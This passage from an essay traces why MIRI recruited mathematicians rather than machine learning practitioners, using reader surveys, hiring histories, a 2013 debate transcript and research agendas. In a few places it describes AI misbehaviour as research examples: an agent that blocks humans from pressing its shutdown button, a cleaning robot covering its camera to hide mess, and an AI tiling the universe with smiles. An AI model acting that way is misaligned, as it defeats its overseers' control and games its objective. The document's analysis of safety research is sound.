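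Another 22% had arrived through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan-fiction novel by Yudkowsky. By 2014 the novel's share had risen to 26%, and the share from *Overcoming Bias* had fallen to 14%. Many able people came to the site this way, but there is no obvious reason a Harry Potter story would attract people who train neural networks.

The Singularity Institute began bringing readers to California in the summer of 2009, when 15 of them shared a house in Santa Clara. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010) dates the Visiting Fellows programme from that June and offers stays of one week to three months. The institute covered flights, food and lodging but paid no stipend. These terms suited students, who made up 41% of the 2012 respondents, better than engineers who would have to give up a salary. One of the first fellows, a software developer from Sweden,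 came during five weeks of holiday from his job.

The institute was selective about whom it recruited. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* gives extra credit for "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" and for skill at "implementing (non-AI) software projects". The 2010 call added "a tendency to win math competitions", although it also welcomed a background in AI. Yudkowsky told readers in late 2009 that mentioning the International Mathematical Olympiad would help get his attention. One reader who had taught high-school students questioned the emphasis on contests, saying that students who were good at contests and little else often tackled only problems they were confident of solving.

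The institute also knew that its readers were rather alike. Anna Salamon, who handled the applications, asked for people who differed from the typical LessWrong reader and might notice what the institute was missing, but she posted the call on LessWrong. Someone forwarded it to SL4, which was unlikely to reach very different people.

Programmers could also help by donating. When an 18-year-old asked what to study, Salamon suggested mathematics, physics, programming or possibly analytic philosophy, and said programming was perhaps the most useful because it could also earn money. The Swedish developer took a software job near San Francisco partly so that he could donate. In *2014 Survey Results*, 1,011 people answered a question about gifts to MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). They reported an average of $512, or about $517,000 in total, though at least three-quarters had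 given nothing. Some programmers who might have applied for research posts may have decided to fund other people's research instead.

From late 2012, MIRI's research workshops brought in some people who had had little or no contact with it before. CFAR first ran the summer fellows programme for MIRI over three weeks in July 2015. The programme had no formal entry requirements, but its organisers looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge. They thought they couldn't have run it a year earlier, when it would have been harder to interest people who were very good at mathematics. By the fifth programme, in 2019, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* invited "mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers".

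### What LessWrong's readers did for a living

LessWrong's 2012 survey had 1,195 respondents, and its 2014 survey had 1,503. The table gives the professions that matter most here.

| Profession | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical computing | 344 (29%) | 477 (32%) |
| Mathematics | 109 (9%) | 121 (8%) |
| Academic computing, except AI | 72 (6%) | 106 (7%) |
| Physics | 66 (6%) | 65 (4%) |
| AI | 39 (3.3%) | 42 (2.8%) |
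| Philosophy | 36 (3%) | 36 (2.4%) |

There were 3.2 practical programmers for every mathematician in 2012 and 3.9 in 2014. AI specialists were only 7% of everyone in computing in the 2014 survey, but that was probably more than their share of the computing workforce at the time. Almost any general recruitment channel would have found few of them. To find many, MIRI would have had to look in places such as machine learning conferences and university laboratories.

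Most readers also worried more about other risks. When asked in 2014 which global catastrophe was most likely, 244 people (16%) chose unfriendly AI, about as many as chose nuclear war and fewer than the 310 who chose an engineered pandemic. If AI specialists answered like everyone else, only about seven of the 42 would have chosen AI, compared with about 20 mathematicians and 77 practical programmers. These figures probably understate how many were concerned, since someone could think a pandemic more likely and still want to work on AI. But seven people is a small pool for an institute that also wanted mathematical talent and commitment, especially if some were still students or lived on another continent.

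### Readers and hires

MIRI hired nine researchers who started between March 2014 and April 2017. In a random sample of nine 2014 respondents, the expected number of AI specialists would be about 0.25, with a 77% chance of none. At least two of the nine hires, LaVictoire and Eisenstat, were clear or probable machine learning practitioners. The makeup of the audience alone is therefore enough to explain why MIRI had so few practitioners, and might have suggested even fewer.

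A random draw from the readership explains the number of mathematicians much less well. Six of the nine had trained in mathematics: Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Critch, Garrabrant, Eisenstat and Herreshoff. Mathematicians made up 8% of the readership, so the expected number is 0.7, and the chance of six or more is about one in 50,000.

That comparison is unfair, though, because the surveys recorded profession, while the six are classified by degree. Soares, LaVictoire, Carey and Herreshoff had all held software or data science jobs, and would probably have ticked "practical computing". Eisenstat might have ticked "AI", and so might Taylor, who had just finished a master's degree. Critch had been a trader. That leaves only Fallenstein and Garrabrant as mathematicians by occupation, and a random sample of nine readers would include two or more mathematicians about 16% of the time. By occupation,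 MIRI's hires look a lot like its readers, and they include twice as many practical programmers as mathematicians.

The result therefore depends on how many of the programmers on LessWrong had studied mathematics, which the surveys did not record. If a quarter of them had, mathematically trained people would make up 16% of the readership, and the chance that nine hires chosen at random from it would include six or more of them would be about one in 1,100. If half had, which seems too many, the chance would still be less than 1%. The readership can therefore explain how many hires had worked as programmers, but hardly how many of those programmers had mathematics degrees. MIRI seems to have picked the mathematicians out of a readership full of programmers, which is what one would expect from its advertisements and reading lists.

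The evidence that it preferred mathematicians to academic computer scientists is weaker. Of the 15 people with doctorates at its 2013 workshops, nine had them in mathematics and four in computer science. The 2012 survey included 109 people in mathematics and 111 in academic computing and AI combined. Drawing 13 people at random from an evenly divided group would produce nine or more mathematicians about 13% of the time, so the makeup of the audience and chance could explain most of the difference.

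### Readers who never applied

Nine hires is a very small sample, and they were not independent, because most had a connection with MIRI before they joined. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) notes that Taylor had been working with the institute in her spare time for many months and that Critch had cofounded CFAR. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) credits the institute's fundraiser and summer workshops for two more appointments, those of Garrabrant and Bárász. MIRI chose from a group closer to a circle of acquaintances than to the readership of a website.

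The survey categories are also rough, because respondents classified themselves. In 2012, 476 of the 1,195 respondents were students, yet 1,121 respondents named a profession, so at least 402 students must have named one. Many probably gave their subject of study, and some of the 109 mathematicians were presumably undergraduates. "AI" could also mean anything from training neural networks to writing logical rules, so the 39 respondents who chose it probably weren't all machine learning practitioners, though other practitioners may have been among the practical programmers.

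A larger problem is that reading a blog is different from applying for a job. Nearly half of the 2012 respondents had never written anything on the site, and 70% had never attended a meetup. The survey's organiser also knew people whose lives largely centred on the community but who never took the survey. If mathematicians were four times as likely as programmers to apply, the institute would have had roughly equal numbers of each to choose from, even if it had no preference between them.

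The recruitment channels may well have discouraged programmers. A site that discusses decision theory and asks for contest winners is more encouraging to a mathematician than to a web developer. An old recruiting page by Yudkowsky warned that even the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, and several readers said it made them doubt they could be useful.

The institute's view of the problem influenced its recruitment channels as well as its mix of skills. Yudkowsky took up blogging partly to find and train researchers, after he had given up his early plan to write an AI. His posts supplied the first material for LessWrong, where machine learning was not a prominent subject. A different founder with the same fears might have written about statistics and neural networks, and attracted different readers.

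The argument also applies to only part of the community. FHI hired through Oxford University, so its philosophers did not need to have come from a blog. Only 36 respondents in each survey worked in philosophy, and none of MIRI's nine hires was known as a philosopher.

### A machine learning student in Montreal

David Krueger, now a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, was one of the few people at the time who both worried about extinction and were learning deep learning. A fellow student had made the case for AI's importance to him in 2007, but he expected human-level AI to be about a century away. In late 2012 he watched an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had just won the ImageNet contest, and came to think it might be only a couple of decades away. He then went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, another leader of the field.

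Krueger already knew that people in what he considered obscure corners of the internet were warning about AI. He thought their arguments were pretty good, although he was never quite convinced that a superintelligent system would necessarily try to take over. He saw talk of an AI takeover as far more fringe than deep learning, which only a handful of research groups were studying at the time.

Krueger hoped that the experts in Montreal would have good reasons not to worry, but found that most of them hadn't thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, he answered that it would eat the earth, and the others looked at him as if he were crazy. He later told Canadian members of parliament that the risk of extinction had been "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

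The subject came up again after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published in 2014. Bengio sent the research group an article that criticised an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, and Krueger defended the people who were worried. The discussion had 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger recommended a series of interviews with AI researchers on LessWrong, which he had only recently found. A LessWrong reader had been emailing experts since about 2011 to ask what they thought of the risk and to make more of them aware of it, so the community did have one small channel into machine learning.

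Krueger believes he was the second person to enter AI largely because of the risk of extinction, a couple of years after Owain Evans. If he is even roughly right, MIRI could not have hired many people like him before 2015, wherever it had advertised. But this is one man's recollection, and he has spent more than a decade arguing with colleagues about the subject. His account of the taboo suggests that others may have had the same worry and kept quiet.

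The taboo would have made recruitment harder in a way that surveys of readers can't measure. A graduate student in logic risked little harm to their reputation by working on self-referential agents, because the result would still be a theorem. A deep learning student who left for an institute that most of the field regarded as eccentric might have found it hard to return.

### Shane Legg's route

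According to TIME, Shane Legg was working as a software engineer when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and decided there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He began a doctorate at an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland, in 2003. His thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian arm of the Singularity Institute. He met Demis Hassabis in 2009 while he was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and Legg later led its technical safety team.

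Legg shared the community's main worry. In a 2011 interview for the LessWrong series, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He and the institute knew about each other, so the recruitment channels can't explain why he didn't join it.

In a blog post quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, Legg gave his impression that the institute trusted only a single, centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system. He thought that betting on "one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" would almost certainly fail. He preferred an organisation that would fund several promising teams, like a venture capital company, and drop those that made no progress. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background, then concentrate on making a particular design safe once one of the teams was making significant progress.

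His reasons partly concerned how much researchers could learn in advance. When the LessWrong interviewer asked whether they should work out how to make AI provably friendly before building general intelligence, Legg called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying early, but expected abstract analysis to be very shaky without a concrete understanding of how such a system would work. Unlike MIRI's logicians, he was also looking for ideas in neuroscience. Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010) announces a talk in which he argued that the field offered useful insights for designing general AI.

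The institute's network may even have helped to create the alternative, DeepMind. The investor Peter Thiel spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit in 2009. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine article, reports that he later provided £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind initially raised. By January 2014, when Google bought DeepMind for $600 million, a practitioner interested in general AI could work there with far more money and computing power than MIRI had.

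A practitioner who wanted to work on safety had far fewer options. DeepMind had little or no safety team in its early years, and Bengio's laboratory had no interest in the subject when Krueger arrived. Most of the alternatives appeared in 2015 and 2016, with the Future of Life Institute's grants and the first safety researchers at OpenAI and Google Brain. Competition from other employers can therefore help explain why MIRI struggled to attract practitioners after 2015, but not why it had none on record in 2014.

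Legg and Krueger had both heard the community's arguments and still chose to work elsewhere, Legg largely because of the institute's view of the problem. But two people who later became prominent are a poor sample, because practitioners who never heard the arguments left no account of how they would have responded.

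## What researchers with machine learning training chose to work on

Sorting researchers by both training and framing roughly tests the first two explanations. If framing determined research style, a machine learning practitioner who accepted MIRI's framing should have written proofs like everyone else at MIRI.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) stated the institute's framing most fully. It argued that where mistakes can kill people, some theoretical insights have to come before the engineering, and that even extensive testing is not enough. In one example, a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. Anyone who checked only the output would have seen a working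 oscillator. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal account of the problem a system has to solve, and of why it will solve it. They worked on describing the problem, because explaining why a system will solve it had to wait for systems that didn't yet exist.

People who framed the problem differently hoped to make AI safe by testing it, having it learn goals from people, or working on safety alongside a particular design. The table groups the main researchers and lists Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell as a prominent outside critic. "Logical uncertainty" is the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that take too long to check.

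| | Agent foundations framing | Another framing |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine learning background | LaVictoire: cooperation between programs, then MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda; Taylor: the 2016 agenda and logical uncertainty; Critch and Carey: the 2016 agenda; Eisenstat: logical uncertainty and decision theory; Herreshoff: self-modifying agents | Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and (by 2016) Dario Amodei: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*; Evans: learning preferences from behaviour; Leike: experimental safety research at DeepMind; Legg: general AI at DeepMind |
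| None on record | Yudkowsky: self-modification and decision theory; Fallenstein: how an agent can trust its successors; Soares: the 2014 research agenda; Garrabrant: logical uncertainty | Karnofsky: AI that proposes plans instead of acting; Amodei (in 2013): limits on feedback between an AI and its users; Drexler: exploratory engineering applied to AI; Bostrom: macrostrategy |

The top row includes anyone with some exposure to machine learning. Of those listed there under the agent foundations framing, only LaVictoire and Eisenstat were clearly or probably practitioners. Amodei appears twice because he changed fields.

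### The October 2013 meeting

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three critics of MIRI's strategy: Karnofsky, who had called the meeting; Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. MIRI (2014) published a long edited transcript.

Only Steinhardt was an AI researcher at the time, so it would be misleading to describe the meeting as machine learning practitioners confronting logicians. Amodei, who later helped found the AI company Anthropic, deferred to Steinhardt on the history of the field, and Karnofsky said he had little background in any of the relevant technical subjects. Steinhardt remarked that it would be stupid to judge Yudkowsky by how well he could implement a machine learning algorithm, because Yudkowsky had spent no time on that skill, and nobody disagreed.

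Yudkowsky wasn't following the field closely either. A year after a deep network won ImageNet, he said of neural networks, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then distinguished the newer networks from older ones whose users, he thought, had been proud of not understanding them.

Muehlhauser, one of MIRI's leaders, said the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". MIRI worked on something else because he thought a safe system would need a different architecture from the start, much as engineers design an autopilot differently from ordinary software. So he could have agreed with a machine learning practitioner about how AI would arrive and still have hired logicians.

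Steinhardt began with three disagreements. He suspected that MIRI overestimated how widely people in AI recognised a system's reasoning about itself as a problem. He also wasn't sure that mathematicians had "the optimal skillset" for the work. Finally, he thought researchers could add safety later in development, which would take more technical work than building it in from the beginning but much less effort to persuade other people.

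### Statistical guarantees and changes of context

Much of the argument was about how far anyone could trust tests. Yudkowsky had no objection to statistics as such. If an AI passes n independent tests drawn from the same source, and the tester started with no idea of the failure rate, a standard formula puts the chance that it fails the next one at

1/(n + 2).

After 1,000 successes, the chance that the next trial fails is about one in 1,000. Yudkowsky said he would trust this guarantee completely if the next trial came from the same source as the earlier ones. But when an AI succeeds 10,000 times in simulation and then acts in the real world, its trials come from a different source. He expected a much larger change when a system became more intelligent than its designers, because it could then do things that no earlier test had allowed.

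Self-modification made the problem worse. If each change to an AI's code has an independent chance ε of corrupting its goals, the chance that the goals survive N changes is

(1 − ε)ᴺ.

If each change an AI makes to itself has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting its goals, the goals have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 changes and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a core that worked with the certainty of a theorem, so that the risk wouldn't accumulate with each change.

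Amodei summed up the disagreement as whether to try harder for formal guarantees or to think in "more statistical terms". He attributed the second view to Steinhardt, who accepted the description. Amodei himself doubted that an AI with parts nobody fully understood, such as a neural network for vision, would necessarily be dangerous.

Yudkowsky rejected part of this summary. He said that first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, was a poor fit for the outside world. He hoped to prove theorems about how an AI reasons, while the AI would reason about the world with probabilities. When Steinhardt said he should be more enthusiastic about statistics, Yudkowsky answered, "I'm a flippin' Bayesian, man." He was content to use a well-understood learning algorithm inside a Friendly AI if it only formed beliefs, but he was more nervous about algorithms that chose actions, particularly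 actions that changed the AI itself.

Yudkowsky's example of a change of context was an AI that makes people happy because its only way of making them smile is to please them. Once it can produce smiling faces directly, it covers the universe with them. Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei thought a system with such a brittle model of the world would fail long before it became dangerous. Steinhardt argued that the world changes all the time, so an AI would need to cope with change just to reach human ability. Yudkowsky replied that the AI had always understood the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers had misunderstood what it was trying to do.

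Steinhardt then asked why values should be more fragile than beliefs. Yudkowsky answered that a false belief leads to bad predictions, so "reality bites back" and the healthy parts of the system can detect the mistake. If something alters a tenth of an AI's utility function, he said, no prediction fails, and nothing in the other nine-tenths marks the change as an error. Steinhardt suggested giving the AI a rule for working out what its utility function should be, so that it would learn its values much as it learns facts. Yudkowsky agreed that it would need such a rule, but guessed that finding it would be 10% of the work and that the other 90% would be designing the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working as the system improved itself.

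### Learning goals from a driver

Steinhardt argued that ordinary AI research was already making some progress on learning values, and gave the example of using inverse reinforcement learning to infer a driver's goals. The programmer supplies a family of possible utility functions, and the program finds the ones that fit the driver's choices.

For example, let a kilometre of firm road cost the driver f and a kilometre of slippery road cost s. One day the driver takes 3 km of firm road instead of 2 km of slippery road, which implies 3f ≤ 2s. Another day the driver takes 2 km of slippery road to avoid 5 km of firm road, which implies 2s ≤ 5f. Together, these choices give

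1.5f ≤ s ≤ 2.5f.

The program has learned that the driver dislikes slippery road 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as firm road, though nobody gave it that information.

Yudkowsky said he had not heard of this as a kind of reinforcement learning. He quickly identified its main limitation: people had already labelled the road as firm or slippery. He would be very impressed by a program that came up with the idea of slipperiness itself. In a harder test, a program that had never heard of video games would watch someone play *Super Mario Bros.* and work out that jumping on one enemy and dodging another both served the goal of survival.

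Steinhardt answered that any AI able to do much harm would have to be good at forming concepts. Yudkowsky thought this was true only of concepts that help with prediction. In his view, whether a patient with severe brain damage is still a person depends partly on values, and an AI could predict everything that happened in the hospital without drawing the line where people would want it. According to MIRI's (2014) summary of the disagreements, all three visitors thought personhood in such a case was a natural category, and Yudkowsky thought it was not.

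Steinhardt's training mattered here because he knew of working programs relevant to the problem and Yudkowsky did not. Yudkowsky understood the method within a minute or two but still thought it left out the hard part. Steinhardt himself said it was nowhere near a general solution.

### Which researchers to recruit

Later in the meeting, Karnofsky described two ways of finding more people: getting mathematicians interested in MIRI's work, or going after more academics in Steinhardt's field. He favoured the second because he thought the problem was too hard for a team that Yudkowsky trained personally and needed a large, varied academic field like string theory. The criticism puzzled Muehlhauser, who saw engaging academics as a large part of his job. Steinhardt said they really differed over which academics to engage, "mathematicians vs. others".

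Yudkowsky doubted that academics would make progress by default. He had repeatedly seen people propose designs for Friendly AI without trying to find out how they would fail, a step that computer security experts take routinely. Karnofsky and Steinhardt thought this would change once people took the subject seriously. Steinhardt said that, for at least the first 100 hours, a newcomer's specific proposals were a poor guide to how promising the person was. He also thought Yudkowsky seemed to judge people's ability by whether they agreed with things Yudkowsky considered obvious. Yudkowsky conceded that it could look that way from outside. If Steinhardt was right, MIRI was selecting people who shared its framing even when it meant to select for ability.

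They also disagreed about how much MIRI had to do before it could hand a problem to someone else. Amodei thought a description in plain English would be enough, because academics could do the mathematics once they understood the aim. Yudkowsky thought he would have to solve 50% to 80% of a problem first. Steinhardt expected that solving this much in advance would attract more researchers, because it would offer them an almost finished paper. However, he would have chosen different problems.

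Yudkowsky and Steinhardt worked through an example. Yudkowsky wanted a design for an AI that pursues a goal, such as stacking red blocks, but has no incentive to stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt first proposed a way to add an off switch to any program. The program would run at no less than half speed and stop within 1,000 operations after a certain input changed from zero to one. Yudkowsky replied that this was a property of the machine, not of the mind running on it, and that an intelligent program would build itself another machine with no switch.

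Steinhardt next suggested an agent that maximizes utility while always remaining ready to shut down when signaled. Yudkowsky pointed out that such an agent could obey this rule and still block people from pressing the shutdown button. Steinhardt accepted the objection and concluded that the hard version of the problem depended on several other problems, which he would rather work on first.

The exchange is evidence against explaining these choices simply by a lack of skills. Steinhardt could formalise one of MIRI's problems as fast as Yudkowsky could state it, and he suspected that specialists in program verification had already solved versions of the easier one. He had at least some of the skills MIRI wanted but preferred other work because he thought it was more useful.

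Karnofsky and Amodei agreed with Steinhardt on many points without having his training in machine learning, so a person didn't need that background to doubt MIRI's approach. But the three were not a random sample, since Karnofsky opened the meeting by saying that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often talked about how bad MIRI's strategy seemed.

When Steinhardt and Muehlhauser talked again in January 2014, Steinhardt said that differences of culture and communication were perhaps a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of MIRI's arguments, according to notes published by MIRI (2014). He would have presented AI safety to other researchers as the problem of avoiding unacceptable software errors in increasingly common autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but said that some people weren't excited by that framing.

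### MIRI's machine learning agenda

In 2016 MIRI let its staff choose their subject. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch, 2016) sets out eight research areas on how to keep increasingly capable learning systems in line with their operators' interests. Three of the four authors had some background in machine learning. The paper concentrates on specifying the right objective and on preventing harm when the objective is slightly wrong.

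MIRI's *New paper* (2016) lists "inductive ambiguity identification" first. The aim is for a learning system to notice when its training data don't settle how to classify a new case. Suppose every poisonous mushroom in the data is red and spotted, and every edible one is brown and plain. The rules "red means poisonous" and "spots mean poisonous" both fit the data perfectly, but they disagree about a plain red mushroom. More formally, if H is the set of rules that fit the data, a new case x is ambiguous when

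h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for some h₁ and h₂ in H.

A safe system would notice this and ask a person. The difficulty is choosing H. If H includes every possible rule, every new case is ambiguous, and if it includes too few, the system will be confident when it shouldn't be.

That August, MIRI expected LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch and Carey to work on the new agenda, and Fallenstein and Garrabrant to work on agent foundations. Only the first four had any machine learning background on record. Choosing four of the six at random would produce this division one time in 15. The pattern was weaker among MIRI's outside collaborators, because Armstrong, a mathematician, was also on the machine learning side. Still, training seemed to influence which subject people took up.

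It had much less effect on research style. The agenda was about machine learning, but its eight problems were theoretical, and the people working on them mostly looked for definitions and proofs.

The work went badly. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* compares Soares's forecasts with his scores for progress in each area, which ran from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable") and were based on the area's largest technical result. Most of the machine learning agenda fell under error tolerance and value specification.

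| Area | 2015 result | 2016 forecast | 2016 result | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and related work | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

These scores are Soares's own ratings of his institute, and a scale that rewards deep technical results probably favours mathematics. But he had expected modest progress in the two areas most relevant to machine learning and was disappointed in both.

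Taylor, who officially led the agenda, wrote in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* that it failed mainly because the problems were very hard. The team had picked them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but had no strong intuition about how to make progress. Taylor and Carey did some work on ambiguity identification, but Taylor later thought it was probably a dead end.

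Taylor also admitted to strongly preferring theory to experiment, and found that the agenda's problems were not well suited to pure theory. In agent foundations, researchers could usually recognise a good solution from its mathematics, but it wasn't clear that some of the machine learning problems could be stated mathematically at all. Taylor kept finding other work more appealing, including logical induction, a method for handling logical uncertainty. Looking back, Taylor thought that choosing this other work had mostly been right, though it had made the official account of who was doing what somewhat misleading.

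A shortage of people who had studied machine learning was probably not MIRI's only gap. Taylor had studied machine learning and led a project about learning systems, but still preferred to write mathematics. A lack of practical experience may have contributed to that preference, but Taylor described it as a bias towards theory and did not mention being unable to run experiments.

In July 2017, MIRI told its supporters that its priorities had shifted somewhat, and that this reflected the departures of Taylor and LaVictoire and the arrival of four new researchers. The machine learning agenda seems to have faded as its authors left or turned to other work.

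Two of the new arrivals, Eisenstat and Herreshoff, had machine learning experience from Google, but they did not take over the agenda. MIRI described Eisenstat's focus as the foundations of reasoning and agency, and listed logical uncertainty and the design of reflective agents among Herreshoff's interests. Both had already helped produce results for MIRI. The skills explanation is hardest to apply to Eisenstat, who could probably train deep networks but joined MIRI to work on logic.

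Late in 2017, MIRI still wanted to run experiments and was looking for software engineers, preferably with machine learning experience, to test more of its ideas in working programs (MIRI, 2017). According to MIRI, the main ideas behind the new direction came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, none of whom had a recorded background in machine learning. Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of it around 2015. The institute's largest move towards experiments therefore came from its theorists, after two of the people who had written its machine learning agenda had left. The theorists chose a kind of experiment that suited them, using type theory as a guide.

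According to MIRI's later account, Soares wrote in December 2020 that this research push had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI (2024) announced that it was also parting ways with its agent foundations team.

### Few advocates among AI researchers

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed "highly reliable agent design", the core of agent foundations. He accepted much of MIRI's case, agreeing that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should worry about any advanced AI they couldn't describe well enough to trust.

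He doubted that the theory would ever apply to the systems people built, and put the chance at about 25%. He had found no case in which researchers had used a complete set of axioms to predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. Even if the research matured and little other safety work took place, he thought it had only about a 20% chance of helping significantly. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other approaches. Among these, he favoured training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Paul Christiano. He was about 75% confident that other work of this kind was more promising than MIRI's.

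Dewey also gave weight to how few AI researchers strongly supported the programme. In 2016, seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers and, on the whole, saw little potential in the work for reducing the risk. Dewey thought MIRI's unusual style and position outside universities explained some of the lack of interest, but the reviewers had generally understood the papers, and some had found parts of them novel and impressive.

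His better reason was that AI researchers were much more interested in some of MIRI's other topics, such as how to specify values and how to design a system that lets people correct it. Stuart Russell had made a closely related problem central to his work. So these researchers were not rejecting topics simply because they came from MIRI or concerned advanced AI.

Dewey himself raised a counterexample from philosophy. He believed MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance, mainly because a few philosophers who had studied it closely thought so, but it had won few supporters in the field. He blamed social barriers for this. He saw less reason to blame them in AI, where even the well-informed advisers he trusted most were unconvinced.

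Reviewers may still have judged the work by the standards of their own training. A researcher who spends years measuring improvements on real systems may be slow to see the value of a theorem about an agent that nobody can build. The work may have had few advocates because practitioners could see a real weakness in it, or because their skills had shaped their idea of what counts as useful research. Dewey's figures don't show which explanation is right, and he expected some of his judgements to turn out wrong. Colleagues, advisers and MIRI staff who read his first draft disagreed with parts of it, and often with one another.

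### What practitioners wrote instead

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is the best example of what practitioners proposed when they set the agenda. Amodei, by then at Google Brain, led the work with his colleague Chris Olah, and the other authors included Steinhardt and Christiano. Two of MIRI's three critics from 2013 had helped write a rival research agenda less than three years later.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described five problems, mostly using a cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or cover its camera so that it no longer sees any mess. It might need more supervision than busy people can give, or try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Finally, it might behave badly in a building unlike the ones it trained in. For each problem, the paper suggested experiments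 on existing systems.

The last of these problems is close to Yudkowsky's change of context. In 2013 Yudkowsky used it to argue that tests could never be enough, and Steinhardt replied that an AI unable to handle change would not achieve much. In 2016 Steinhardt and his co-authors treated it as something researchers could measure by training a system under one set of conditions and seeing how much worse it did under another. They had no proof that would cover a superintelligent system, but they could start work at once and compare methods.

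MIRI's machine learning agenda appeared within weeks of the Google researchers' agenda, and its authors also had some machine learning background. Both groups worried about badly specified objectives and unintended side effects, but the Google researchers proposed experiments on existing systems, while MIRI mainly looked for theory that would apply to much more capable ones. This is the closest available case to a controlled comparison, but the groups differed in several ways. The Google researchers trained models professionally and had access to a large company's computers, while most of MIRI's team had doctorates in mathematics or a strong preference for theory.

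The Google agenda also led MIRI to spend less time trying to interest AI researchers in general and more time working with people it already knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind.

### People who chose their employers

In the top row of the table, people with the agent foundations framing mostly did theory, while several people with other framings ran or proposed experiments. Framing therefore seems to predict research style better than training does, although people didn't end up in these cells by chance.

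Suppose 100 machine learning practitioners and 100 logicians hear MIRI's arguments, and five practitioners and 40 logicians accept its framing. MIRI hires only from those 45, and everyone it hires writes proofs. Training made a large difference before hiring, when 95 practitioners rejected the framing and went elsewhere. But an observer who compared only the people at MIRI would see practitioners and logicians working in the same way, and might conclude that training made no difference. MIRI did select in roughly this way, since for years it wanted new researchers to share its taste in problems very closely.

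The most useful cases are people who could have worked in either style, because a lack of skill can't explain what they chose. Eisenstat probably could have, and he chose logic. Leike had written mostly proofs before he went to DeepMind to do experimental safety research. Legg had helped define a mathematical measure of an agent's intelligence, which Soares and Fallenstein of MIRI cited as the type of formalisation they were looking for, but he chose to build systems at DeepMind.

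All three chose work that fitted their view of the problem, which favours the framing explanation. But each was unusually versatile and free to choose an employer, so their cases don't show what would have happened to a typical MIRI logician who learned to train models. The table also doesn't include an experienced experimentalist who accepted MIRI's framing and worked there for several years, which would be the best test of the skills explanation.

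## How hard it was to learn machine learning

A logician who joined MIRI in 2014 and wanted to run experiments would first have had to learn to train models. If that took a few months, the shortage of practitioners was largely a choice, because MIRI could have trained its own, but if it took several years, a small institute might never have managed it, whatever its staff believed about AI. Nobody measured how long MIRI's researchers would have needed, but economists have measured how much scientists lose when they change subject, and several well-known AI safety researchers entered machine learning from other fields.

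MIRI's staff could retrain. Soares went from software engineering to a research post in logic in about a year, mostly by reading textbooks. He also had a list of courses, a workshop to prepare for, and colleagues who could check his proofs. Nobody on MIRI's research team in 2014 could have given the same help to someone learning to train neural networks, as far as their biographies show.

### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

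More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1992, and about a third settled in the United States. Many worked on subjects in which Soviet mathematics was strong, such as differential equations, so Americans in those subjects suddenly had many more new competitors than Americans in other subjects. Borjas and Doran used this difference in *Cognitive Mobility* (2015) to study how 34,318 American mathematicians changed fields.

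They called the ten most popular fields in the Soviet Union "Soviet-style" and the other 63 "American-style". A mathematician who begins in a Soviet-style field should move only if

M_A − C > M_S + g,

where M_S and M_A are the mathematician's productivity in the old and new fields, C is the cost of moving, and g is the change in productivity that the newcomers cause. The cost includes retraining, finding new collaborators and sometimes changing institution. Before the influx, Americans who had started in Soviet-style fields wrote 30% to 35% of their later papers in other fields. By 2005 the figure was about 50%.

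Borjas and Doran also measured the time between each mathematician's consecutive papers.

| Time to the next paper | Before 1992 | After 1992 |
|---|---|---|
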